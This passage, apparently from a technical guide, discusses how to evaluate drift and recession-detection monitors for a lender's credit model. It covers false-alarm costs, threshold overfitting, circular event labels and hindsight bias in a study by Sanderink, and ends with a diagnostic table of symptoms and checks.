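A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% a day produces about 2.5 false alarms in a year of 252 trading days, and the chance of at least one is 92% if days are independent. If the lender runs the monitor every calendar day, the number rises to 3.7 a year. A monthly monitor with the same 1% rate per check would produce one false alarm about every eight years.

Suppose a false alarm stops lending for a month. The lender loses 3,000 in profit and pays 1,000 to restart, so 2.5 false alarms a year cost it about 10,000. Lending through the first six months of a recession would cost it 12,000, so if recessions come once a decade, the lender would be better off without this alarm. It could instead use the alarm to trigger a cheaper response, such as a review of recent applications.

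Alarms often come in clusters, because a running score that is high today will probably be high tomorrow. The lender should therefore count separate episodes as well as alarm days. Sanderink's alarm based on partial outcomes had a false-alarm rate of 9.9%, or about 25 days a year, but those days may belong to only a few episodes.

### How a test can mislead

Even a large test is misleading if the lender used the test period to choose its settings. If it tries 20 useless thresholds, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Sanderink avoided this by fixing the thresholds first and evaluating the holdout only once, but admits to developing the method already knowing what kind of failure occurred in 2024. The whole-period results are even weaker evidence, because 87% of the days included in the gate's figures come from the years used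 to set its threshold.

Another mistake is to use the signal under test to define the events it should detect. Sanderink's list of concept shifts, for example, includes a fall in ranking accuracy only if there was no unusual input drift beforehand. On these events, a monitor based on input drift had an AUROC of 0.393. Sanderink acknowledges that this definition partly explains the monitor's poor performance. We would expect an AUROC below 0.5 if the labels had selected events that followed low drift.

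The alarm based on partial outcomes scored 0.760 on the same events. Sanderink considers this comparison free of circularity because the labels didn't use partial outcomes. That keeps circularity out of the 0.760 score, but the labels still put the drift monitor at a disadvantage, which exaggerates the gap between the two. The lender would make the same mistake if it used its filter to label past months as recessions, then tested the filter on those months. It should use official recession dates or actual defaults instead.

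Hindsight can also affect which cases enter the test, as it did with Sanderink's list of AI-related stocks. The ungated strategy appeared to earn 87.4% a year beyond what standard market factors explain, and none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the returns matched its success. As Sanderink points out, these tests can't detect hindsight because they take the list as given. Fixing the list in 2016, when the data begin, would have avoided the problem. Similarly, a lender that replays a recession using only the branches still open today would leave out those that did worst.

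Finally, many days of data may contain few changes of regime. Sanderink chose by hand the eight periods used to compare the gate with the VIX rule, and the difference between them in the five crises was not statistically significant. Being right in seven periods out of eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run success rate as low as 53%. If the lender's system handles all three recessions in its records, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 37%, however many loans the records hold from those recessions.

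### Diagnosing problems

The table lists problems that may appear during the test or later in use.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration is good on random held-out loans but poor in a held-out recession | Training and random test loans came from the same mix of regimes | Compare predicted and actual defaults in each regime |
| The input-only monitor raises an alarm but defaults match predictions | New applicants who repay as predicted, or a change in how the form records data | Check units and missing values, then wait for the new applicants' outcomes |
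| Defaults exceed predictions while members agree and inputs look normal | Concept shift, or errors in the recorded outcomes | Audit a sample of defaults and look at early missed payments |
| Overall defaults look normal but one broker or region does badly | A subgroup missing from training, or a broker exploiting a shared error | Count similar loans in the training data and send new ones to an underwriter |
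| In a replay, the system reacts before the first outcomes could have arrived | The filter detected the change, or outcomes leaked into the replay | Switch off the filter and check the date on which each outcome became available |
| Removing a defence changes nothing | Another defence covers the same shift, or the removed one still acts elsewhere | Remove both, try another shift, and trace every use of the signal |
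| Alarms are frequent in ordinary months | A threshold set on too few independent months, a seasonal pattern, or a new batch size | Count episodes and reset the threshold on separate ordinary months |
| Lending never restarts | The gate needs good outcomes but the lender is making no loans | Make a small random sample of loans |
| The system's advantage disappears when one recession is left out | Too few regime changes, or settings fitted to that recession | Repeat the test leaving out each recession in turn |
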